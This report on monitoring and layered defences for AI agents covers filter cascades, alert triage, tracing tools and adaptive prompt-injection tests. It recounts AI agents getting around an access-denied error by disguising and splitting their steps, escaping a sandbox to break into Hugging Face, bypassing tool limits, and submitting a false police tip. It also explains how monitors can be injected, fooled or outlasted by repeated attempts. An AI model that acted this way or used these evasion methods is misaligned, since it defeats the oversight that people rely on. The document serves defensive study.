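The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of hand-written firewall rules. It did well here partly because the people who wrote it have long known about path traversal, while the trained filters had no examples of these attacks in their training data. Jev's developers haven't disclosed its training data, which may have included these public attacks.

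A fairer test of new attacks used exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. With the rules in front, the cascade escalated 73 percent of the exploits, compared with 98 percent for Jev alone. The cascade escalated only 29 percent of attacks that bypass a login. These requests may contain nothing that looks like an attack, and the rules scored most of them zero, the same as ordinary traffic.

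Jev may lead on these exploits partly because it responds to the shape of the requests as well as the attacks in them. The researchers made a harmless version of each of 62 exploit requests by replacing the attack with a legitimate value. Jev forwarded all 62 attacks, but also 37 percent of the harmless versions. The rules forwarded 74 percent of the attacks and only 2 percent of the harmless versions.

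Web requests resemble prompts in that attackers can write them, attacks are rare, and new kinds keep appearing. But a web attack has to work on conventional software, so it usually needs particular characters or commands, which is why old rules can sometimes catch new attacks. A June 2021 version of the OWASP rules blocked every test example of Log4Shell, an attack that became public that December, when it was in an ordinary field of the request, because a general rule about shell commands happened to match it. That rule doesn't check the request's headers, where the same version blocked only 2 percent of the examples.

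A jailbreak or prompt injection can use any wording that the model will follow, so the OWASP rules' 97 percent is a poor guide to how well rules would filter prompts. GuardChain's patterns caught just one of 3,196 unfamiliar jailbreaks. The trained filters' failure is more likely to carry over to prompts, because Majhi and colleagues found the same problem there. The web study's requests were also at most 1,000 characters long before the researchers inserted an attack, whereas an injection can be buried in a long document.

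### How much traffic the expensive check can handle

The cost formula treats e as a constant, but it can vary a lot between services. Kisielewicz and colleagues examined 21 websites with at least 50 harmless test requests each. Jev forwarded no requests from 11 of the websites but 88 percent of those from another, whose software kept sending a stray pair of brackets. An organisation that set one threshold for all its applications could therefore spend most of its budget on a harmless quirk in one of them.

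An attacker can also raise the escalation rate, e, on purpose. When the researchers added about 3,000 characters of meaningless data to harmless requests, Jev forwarded 43 percent of them to the expensive check and Clef forwarded 97 percent. Suppose the expensive check can handle ten requests per second. At an escalation rate of 5 percent, 200 ordinary requests per second would fill it. Padded requests would fill it at about 23 per second with Jev as the filter, or about 10 with Clef. The operator has to decide in advance whether forwarded requests beyond that capacity should wait, fail or pass unchecked.

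Even at normal escalation rates, the expensive check can cost more in total than the filter. The two cost the same when c₁ = e·c₂. With Jev forwarding 5 percent of the traffic, this happens when one expensive check costs as much as 20 Jev calls, or about $0.0005. At ten million requests a day, 5 percent is 500,000 expensive checks. At one cent each, they would cost about $1.8 million a year, so replacing Jev with a cheaper filter would hardly affect the total.

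### When a cheap filter can come first

A filter is safest when it sorts traffic by a known fact rather than by how suspicious the text looks. Examples are a list of the web addresses that lead to a model, and auto mode's rule that tools which can't change anything don't need the classifier. Neither depends on recognising an attack, so an attack can't get past them by being unfamiliar, although somebody has to keep the list complete. These rules can remove a lot of traffic before any trained filter runs.

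If the filter does have to estimate harm, the organisation should test it on kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. ModernBERT scored 99.8 percent on path traversal attacks when its training data included them, but that score did not predict how much worse it would do when they were left out. Since identical training runs produced different results, the organisation must test the exact version it will use and repeat the test after every update.

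The organisation also needs enough example attacks to set the threshold. Li repeatedly used half of the data to choose a threshold meant to miss 5 percent of the relevant cases, then measured the miss rate on the other half. The 95th percentile of the miss rate was between 10 and 17 percent on tasks with 100 to 200 such cases, and between 6 and 8 percent on a task with 800. A filter that narrowly meets its target in one test may therefore miss many more cases in use.

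No advance test can include every future attack, so the expensive check should also cover a random sample of the traffic the filter passed. The sample has to be random because some missed attacks get the same scores as harmless traffic, and a sample of borderline cases would leave them out.

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, including 10,000 attacks. Its filter forwards 500,000 requests to the expensive check, including 6,000 of the attacks, and lets the other 9.5 million through. A 1 percent sample of the requests let through contains 95,000 requests, about 40 of them attacks. If the expensive check has 90 percent recall, it finds 36 of these, and multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 3,600 missed attacks. The check also finds 5,400 of the 6,000 attacks that the filter forwarded, so the filter's estimated recall is 5,400 / (5,400 + 3,600), or 60 percent. This estimate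 is correct because the expensive check misses the same share of attacks in both groups. In practice, the check may do worse on attacks that got past the filter, which would make the estimate too high.

The sample adds 95,000 examinations to the existing 500,000, an increase of 19 percent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the expensive check would flag about 95 harmless requests in the sample along with the 36 attacks, so a person would have to review the alerts before anyone relied on the estimate.

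Sampling can reveal within a day that the filter is missing a widespread attack, but it offers almost no protection against a single malicious email, which has a 1 percent chance of being sampled. If one missed email could make the assistant send out confidential files, the expensive check should run on every call that sends files, whatever score the filter gave the email.

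## Which findings should block, and which should go to analysts?

A check that reads every file-sending call still needs a rule for what to do when it finds something. It can block the call, or let it go ahead and alert an analyst. To choose between them, an organisation has to compare the harm done by a wrong block, a wrong alert and an alert that comes too late.

### What each mistake costs

A wrong block interrupts legitimate work. This does little harm when a coding agent in auto mode can try another way, but more when a chatbot refuses a paying customer. A wrong alert takes up an analyst's time, and a long run of them may make analysts quicker to dismiss the next one. Reviewers do sometimes dismiss correct flags. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, such as those where a model can earn rewards by cheating, and found that human reviewers had wrongly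 rejected some flags as false alarms. This left flawed environments in training for longer.

The cost of a late alert depends on how much of the harm an analyst can still prevent or undo. Let r be that share. Let q be the probability that a flagged action is really harmful, H the cost of the harm, B the cost of blocking a harmless action, and A the cost of having an analyst read an alert. The average cost per flag is then:

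blocking: (1 − q)B

alerting: A + q(1 − r)H

Suppose one flag in 20 is correct, a wrong block costs $20, reading an alert costs $5, and a harmful action costs $2,000. These figures are invented. Blocking costs 0.95 × $20, or $19 per flag. If the action deletes files and the company can undo 95 percent of the harm from backups, alerting costs $5 + 0.05 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $10 per flag. If the action emails files to an outsider, the company can't get them back, so alerting costs $5 + 0.05 × $2,000, or $105. The company should therefore block the emails and send the deletions to an analyst, even if the detector is equally precise on both.

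Reading an alert saves qrH on average, so it's worth an analyst's time only if qrH is more than A. For the deletions, at least one flag in 380 has to be correct. An organisation could therefore accept very low precision, but it would need enough analysts to read all the flags.

### How many alerts can analysts read?

Anthropic's final cascade would have refused 0.05 percent of production traffic. If a service with ten million exchanges a day sent that share to analysts instead, they would get 5,000 alerts daily. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 417 hours to read, so the service would need 70 analysts on duty every day, including weekends, each reading alerts for six hours.

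Suppose 100 of the ten million exchanges are harmful and 80 of them are among the 5,000 flags. Only 1.6 percent of the flags are correct, and each analyst finds about one real case a day. Blocking all 5,000 would need no analysts and would wrongly stop about one exchange in 2,000. Users might therefore tolerate a flag rate that is far too high for analysts to review.

Deduplication, which groups alerts with the same cause, can reduce analysts' work. In the web traffic study, for example, one website's software kept sending a stray pair of brackets, and the filter flagged most of its requests. An analyst needs to examine such a quirk only once. A second model can also review each flag before a person does. The table assumes that 3,000 of the 5,000 flags come from 30 harmless quirks, and that the second model keeps 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones.

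| Treatment | Alerts to read per day | Analysts on duty | Real cases among the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 70 | 80 |
| Deduplication | 2,030 | 29 | 80 |
| Second model | 318 | 5 | 72 |
| Both | 170 | 3 | 72 |

The second model saves more work in this example, but misses eight real cases a day. At one cent per review, it would cost $50 a day. As in any cascade, its benefit depends on its mistakes being different from the detector's.

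Deduplication can also lose real cases. If the system groups alerts by similar wording, an attacker's message may end up in a group that an analyst has already closed as harmless. It is safer to group by known facts, such as the application and the template that produced the text, and to reopen the group when something important changes, such as the destination of a tool call.

### OpenAI's review of its coding agents

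OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents provides a real figure for alert volume, though all the figures come from OpenAI. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company described a system that had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. It read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, then assigned a category and a severity, and suspicious cases went to people.

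About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one in 20,000, a tenth of the rate in the example above. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

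In one case, an agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. It disguised suspicious content and split its work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. A check on each tool call might have passed every step, whereas a review of the whole session could connect them. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour, and rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them. An alert that comes too late to stop an action can still lead to a fix that prevents later ones.

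OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on real traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. But catching the reported cases is an easy test, because employees are more likely to report conspicuous behaviour. The lack of alerts at the highest severity is therefore only modest evidence that nothing that serious happened.

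The system also didn't cover a small share of the coding traffic (less than 0.1 percent), mostly from custom or local setups. If there were 20 million sessions, that could be as many as 20,000, and they weren't a random sample. There was a larger gap outside coding work. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the escape that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face began during internal cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running.

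OpenAI has since expanded the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response:

1. Activation probes scan the model's internal state. OpenAI sets them to miss as little as possible, at the price of false alarms. A random 5 percent of the activity that they pass also goes to the next layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Internal coding traffic and training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes, so the next layer reads all of it.
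2. A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For internal coding traffic, it now does so at the end of every turn.
3. An investigating agent examines suspicious cases. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other system records before it decides whether to alert a person.

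OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the formula, r would have been close to 1 for the break-in. The replay is a weaker test than a new attack would be, because OpenAI had expanded the monitors in response to this incident.

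An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a misconfigured name-lookup service to reach the internet. Monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation.

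### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip mentioned a person seen near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal reports, citing the police, that Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it from Anthropic the following week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Without any involvement from Anthropic's monitoring, the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

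Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places such forms in one of four categories of unintended action. In the other three, models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

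Anthropic's earlier practice may help explain the delay. In August Anthropic wrote that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample can easily miss a single session. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests also went unnoticed for months. The earliest that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and the company did not start searching until July 23.

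After discovering that this search had missed an incident, Anthropic widened it to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. On September 9 Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic found the police tip 19 days later. The tip was much less severe, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it shows that a clean result from a search for break-ins doesn't rule out other kinds of harm.

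In the police website case, a block would have been better than an alert. The model's instructions barred it from logging in and sharing personal information but allowed it to submit forms. A fixed rule could have stopped all form submissions on live websites without analyzing their content. In a test, a wrong block does little more than make the run fail, but a false statement may be impossible to withdraw once the police have it.

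Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. Its new detection and blocking tools blocked all of the reported cases in testing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This result is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a tool that blocked every web request would also pass the test.

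### Connecting a verdict to what the machine did

An alert about an injected instruction in an email is more urgent if the agent then connected to an unfamiliar server. To check this, an analyst has to match the text the detector flagged with events the operating system recorded. AgentSight, AgentLoupe and a newer tool, Agent-Warden, are meant to automate part or all of this. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe.

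AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues presented in August 2025, gets the readable text by attaching to the encryption library's send and receive functions, so the agent needs no changes. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its child processes. When AgentSight links an answer to later events by timing, it uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. A language model judges the combined record asynchronously, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

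The staged attack in the first section was AgentSight's only security test. The other two cases involved an agent stuck in a loop and a team of agents delaying each other. The developers therefore have no recall or false-positive rate for AgentSight. It slowed tasks by between 0.4 percent, for compiling code, and 4.9 percent, for writing it, with three runs of each task.

AgentLoupe uses labels to trace the delayed actions that AgentSight can miss. It gives each new prompt a number and attaches that number to the process that sent the prompt. When the process writes a file, the file gets the number too, and so does any process that later opens or runs that file. Network connections carry the number in a similar way.

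Bao and colleagues used two test cases, both staged attacks. In one, a scheduled job opened a network connection. In the other, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file, and a separate session later followed it. After AgentLoupe traced them, a language model rated both as serious, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Two successes are too few to show whether those scores are well calibrated.

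If every process that reads a labelled file passes the label on, labels can also spread until much of the machine appears connected to one prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording only a link to the old one. It also cuts off very long captured text and marks it as incomplete, so an analyst may not have the whole prompt.

Agent-Warden (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't read prompts. It marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules. A child process inherits the mark, a marked process marks any file it writes, and a marked file marks any process that reads it. When a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark too. This last rule keeps short-lived processes connected to the agent, but it can mark a parent that never used the child's output.

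In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program then read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the tool on two machines. Every run used the same prepared chain, so the test shows that the tool's results are repeatable, but not how often it would miss a different chain.

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
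|---|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts and answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links events by | Ancestry, timing and matching text | Labels on processes, files and connections | Marks on processes and files |
| Security test | One staged attack | Two staged attacks | One prepared chain, 120 runs |
| Slowdown | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |
| Known gaps | Delayed actions, unrelated processes | Unknown rates of false and missing links | Network connections, some file access methods, marks lost on restart |

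The slowdowns were measured on different tasks and machines. On the computer that Bao and colleagues used, AgentSight slowed the same three tasks by 1.7 to 4.5 percent, so AgentLoupe's labels do add to the slowdown. The tools also have to run on the machine where the agent acts, so a company that uses an agent hosted by someone else would have to rely on the provider for such records.

Agent-Warden can complement the other two, but it can't replace a semantic check. It can show that a file the agent wrote reached another program, but not whether the user asked for that. None of the three tests used a large body of harmless activity, so nobody knows how many false alerts these tools would add to an analyst's queue.

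### Recording what should have happened

System events can't directly show that a step was missed, such as a manager's approval before the assistant sent a file. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a model for such cases. An organisation first writes down the events it expects, with the person or program responsible, the deadline, the required order and the acceptable sources of evidence. The monitor then compares records with these expectations.

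Each comparison has one of three results. It is true if the record meets every condition, false if an established fact conflicts with a condition, and unknown if something important is unresolved, such as who gave the approval. The monitor separately checks whether the sources it needed were working at the time. Together, these results determine the state of the expected event. For a rule that a manager must approve a file before the assistant sends it, the states could be:

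| Approval record | Was the approval log working? | State |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approval before the file was sent | Yes | Observed |
| No approval | Yes | Unobserved |
| No approval | No, or unclear | Unknown |
| Approval came after the file was sent | Yes | Violated |

If approval of the file is unobserved, the manager might still have agreed by phone. But an unobserved approval deserves a different response from an unknown one, which may only require someone to repair the log.

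Brömme also defines a ratio, M/D, where D is the number of events that should have happened by a given time and M is the number of those that were observed. If ten events were due, and seven were observed, one was violated and two are unknown, the ratio is 0.7. The ratio measures how much of the expected evidence exists, so a process can score 1 and still do harm that no rule anticipated.

A classifier's output enters the model as a claim, not proof. If a classifier labels a message as an approval, the monitor stores the input, the output, the classifier's version and what is known about its errors. The organisation's policy determines how much weight the claim gets, but the claim can't establish a match by itself. Brömme also keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the possible impact, so an analyst can put weak evidence of a destructive action ahead of strong evidence of a trivial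 one.

The model is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it. It produces findings for analysts or for a separate system with authority to block. Its main practical difficulty is probably the list of expected events. An agent's task changes with each request, so organisations would struggle to write a complete list, just as they struggle to write exact permissions. Poor logging would also leave many events in the unknown state and give analysts another long queue. The model seems best suited to a few fixed steps, such as approval for payments or outgoing files.

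### What to log, and how long to keep it

A SIEM can connect a gateway's verdict to other events only if their records share some fields. Brömme's minimum for each record is the event type, who acted, what they acted on, the time or position in a sequence, the record's source, the policy version in force, and a reference to the evidence. A record of a finding also needs its own identifier, an identifier for the process it belongs to, and the monitor's version.

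For each semantic check, the gateway should also log the score, the threshold and the action taken. It should do this for exchanges that passed as well as those it flagged, because the organisation needs both to calculate a flag rate or test a new threshold on past traffic. It also needs to log the tool calls and, where the application provides it, the origin of each passage in the prompt. The log should have separate fields for when an event happened and when its record arrived, because a late record could otherwise make an approval appear to come after the action it approved. The agent must not be able to change any of these records.

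Recording the full text is riskier because prompts can contain personal data, passwords and confidential documents. A log of every prompt would give an intruder or a curious employee much of what the security checks are supposed to protect. AgentSight and AgentLoupe create the same risk because they store decrypted text. OpenAI's monitor reads complete sessions but passes only suspicious ones to people. That reduces how much employees read about each other, but the full text still has to exist somewhere for the monitor to read.

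An operator can reduce the exposure by sending the SIEM only the fields above and a reference to the full text, which is kept in a separate store that few people can open. The SIEM can also hold a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, so that analysts can later check that the stored copy hasn't changed. But detectors can't judge meaning from a hash, so it can't replace the text.

Keeping transcripts longer helps detection but reduces privacy. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the text of the police tip would have been gone six weeks before anyone looked for it. The search of 481 million transcripts was also possible only because the company had kept them. An organisation could keep flagged exchanges and a random sample for longer than the rest. At 10 kilobytes per exchange, the service with ten million exchanges a day would produce 100 gigabytes of text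 daily, but its 5,000 flagged exchanges would take up only 50 megabytes. Deleting the rest sooner protects most users' privacy, but the deleted exchanges will usually include those from any incident that no detector flagged.

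## How well do semantic checks hold up when attackers adapt?

A detector can also miss an attack because it was written to evade that detector. Most of the tests so far used attacks that weren't adapted in this way, so they probably overestimate recall against a determined attacker.

### The monitor reads the attacker's text

A semantic monitor has to process the content of a message, so if the monitor is a language model, instructions in the message can influence it just as they influence the model it protects. A firewall rule that filters by destination works the same way regardless of the message's content.

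Brömme points out that such an attack may involve no suspicious action. For example, a misled agent could write a report that includes text meant to sway the monitor. Every step would follow the rules, and the text would reach the monitor through the normal channel. A one-way channel prevents the agent from changing the monitor's settings, but the agent can still send the monitor hostile text.

The monitor may also interpret text differently from the model it protects. A small classifier may not recognise misspelt words that a larger model can interpret, which could explain some of LightGBM's low scores on disguised prompts. A classifier can also misjudge what a tool call will do when it runs. Anthropic describes a deletion command whose target is stored in a variable. If the variable's value isn't in the conversation, auto mode's classifier can't determine what the command would delete,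 so it blocks the command until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out. This works when the classifier can detect that information is missing, but not when it misinterprets a command that looks clear.

### Limiting what a manipulated monitor can do

One precaution is to show the monitor less text, as auto mode does by withholding tool results from its classifier. Some of an attacker's words may still reach the classifier, because the agent can copy them into a command. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that other people may be able to edit in a shared project. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) notes that too much context makes a monitor slower, more expensive and more exposed to injection, but that the monitor still needs enough context to make a decision.

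Another precaution is to limit the monitor's powers. Brömme proposes that ordinary, hardened software collect the records and an isolated model interpret them. The model would have no credentials and couldn't change its settings, the stored evidence or earlier findings. The monitored agent shouldn't have these powers either. Claude Code applies part of this principle. A project's settings files can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks, and the classifier blocks the agent's attempts to alter session transcripts.

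Brömme's model also can't enforce its verdicts, but an inline check needs some power to do so. The risk depends on what a manipulated verdict can change. In Claude Code, deny rules run before the classifier, so an attacker who fooled the classifier still couldn't get a forbidden action approved. In Yang's hybrid, the judge can only make a rule's verdict stricter, so a judge that approved everything would leave the system as safe as the rules alone. An attacker could still try to make the judge block harmless work.

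An isolated monitor can still be wrong. Brömme therefore treats each verdict as one piece of evidence, not as independent confirmation of the process the monitor reads. Suppose an agent writes that a manager has approved a payment, and a classifier reads this and reports an approval. Both records depend on the agent's statement, whereas a record from the approval system would be separate evidence. One of Anthropic's transcript monitors had this weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

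### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks written without reference to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries an attack against the defence, observes the result and revises the attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the second kind. A language model writes an injection, the test system counts how many of several user tasks the injection hijacks, and the model uses that score to write a better one. The attacking model isn't told which defence is running and has no access to the protected model's internals, so an outsider could do much the same.

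Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded. PIGuard's perfect score on the fixed attacks may have been misleading, because in Liu's study it flagged about 30 percent of harmless tool outputs from the same benchmark. Of the five defences that nearly eliminated the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against adaptive ones.

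Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document or message required, without naming an action. Almost any action could fit such a request, so a check that compares actions with the request has little basis for flagging an attack.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a larger gap. Defences such as PIGuard did well against fixed attacks but let up to 50.0 percent of adaptive attacks through on a small open model. The fixed test covered 420 cases, while the adaptive test covered 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so some of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

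Controls on actions have had less adaptive testing than detectors. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with another small model. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. Because the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed ones, it was not a demanding test. The researchers call their result one small data point and leave stronger attacks for later work.

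In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked answers before the user received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can work well when developers know exactly which secrets to look for.

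### How many attempts does the attacker get?

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures showing that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, but 20.0 percent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.0 percent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

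If Sol's 15 attempts had been independent, about 38 percent of the attacks would have succeeded:

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 0.38

The lower real figure suggests that some attacks keep failing when repeated. But repetition can still help an attacker a lot. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of the older Claude Opus 4.5 in which the success rate rose from 4.7 percent for one attempt to 33.6 percent for ten and 63.0 percent for a hundred. These figures measure the models' own resistance, but the same problem applies to a separate monitor if an attacker can keep trying.

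### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic published results from two outside evaluations of auto mode. Anthropic says it "worked with" Apollo Research on the first and commissioned the second from Trajectory Labs. Apollo, a British AI safety company, also sells a monitoring product for agents.

Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and many other kinds of failure. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment. Apollo retested the classifier with attacks Anthropic had not received.

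The classifier caught about half of these new attacks that it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The held-out set is good evidence that the improvements weren't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. The overall rate is less informative because it includes the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened classifier, so some of the improvement could come from blocking more actions of every kind. The comparison also uses the same attacks before and after the changes, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do by adapting to the new version. Anthropic warns against using the 7 percent as an estimate for real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

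Monitors change often, so such tests need repeating. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* reports that a September pilot on Auto-review, the equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex, also found vulnerabilities, and that Apollo and OpenAI are working to reduce them.

### None of 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't received, running each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

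| Models | Check | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, average | None | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09 percent, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three models with 720 attempts each. The test therefore gives almost no information about how much auto mode's classifier helps.

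The test provides better evidence for OpenAI's check, because Sol was easier to attack. Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 69 percent, from 137 to 42 out of 720. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so these figures may no longer apply.

Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 0.4 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval) if all the attempts were independent. But the test repeated 72 scenarios. If every repetition gave the same result as the first, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 4 percent.

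The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that wasn't among those tested. They were new to the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to those models or to auto mode's classifier. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

Simon Willison (2026), who made the two-model proposal that CaMeL builds on, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result.

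Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed an attack outside the test set that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in up to 80 percent of his attempts. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he ran each of three variants only five times, so the success rate is very uncertain. But even one success shows that the zero doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Rehberger says Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security.

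*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers had defeated most of twelve published defences. It adds that surviving automated attacks is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because human experts can find weaknesses that automated methods miss.

### Do more layers help, or only isolation?

Anthropic argues that layers with different blind spots, such as auto mode's classifier and its probe on tool results, strengthen each other. It makes a similar case for combining checks on actions with monitors that read the agent's reasoning. The action checks may catch a forbidden action even when the reasoning doesn't show its purpose, and the monitors may catch a harmful aim behind actions that look harmless.

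How many more attempts an attacker needs after a second check is added depends on what the attacker can learn. Suppose two checks each miss one attempt in ten, and their errors are independent. An attacker would need about 100 attempts on average to get past both. If the attacker could tell which check stopped each attempt, and could work out how to get past each one separately, about 20 would be enough. The defender can make this harder by not revealing which check blocked an attempt.

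Logs of failed attacks can also help, but only if the attempts happen on the defender's systems. Anyone can install a product such as Claude Code and practise on a private copy, so the victim might see only the attack that works. Practising this way is less reliable when the target organisation has its own rules and private context.

Semantic checks can still make it hard for attackers to succeed. Anthropic's red-teamers, for example, found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries against the company's final cascade. Narisetty and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful as one layer of defence, but they object that a detector can reduce the number of incidents but can't guarantee a limit on them. Schneier similarly considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

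Willison and Rehberger want isolation to be the main defense. After the disclosure, Willison endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their outbound connections and keep credentials away from them. The advice also includes monitoring the agents, so it doesn't rule out semantic checks. Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule wherever a user needs a hard guarantee. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a classifier provides enough protection when an agent runs outside a sandbox with access to valuable data.

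The case for isolation is stronger for attacks that could cause serious harm, because a classifier's miss rate can rise once attackers find one new way around it. But even correctly configured isolation can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its work, such as by putting confidential information in a permitted reply. A semantic check may catch that, but the organisation shouldn't grant the access if it couldn't tolerate the check failing.

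A blocking check can also interfere with recovery. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command. Operators therefore need a way to stop an agent and everything it has started without going through the classifier.
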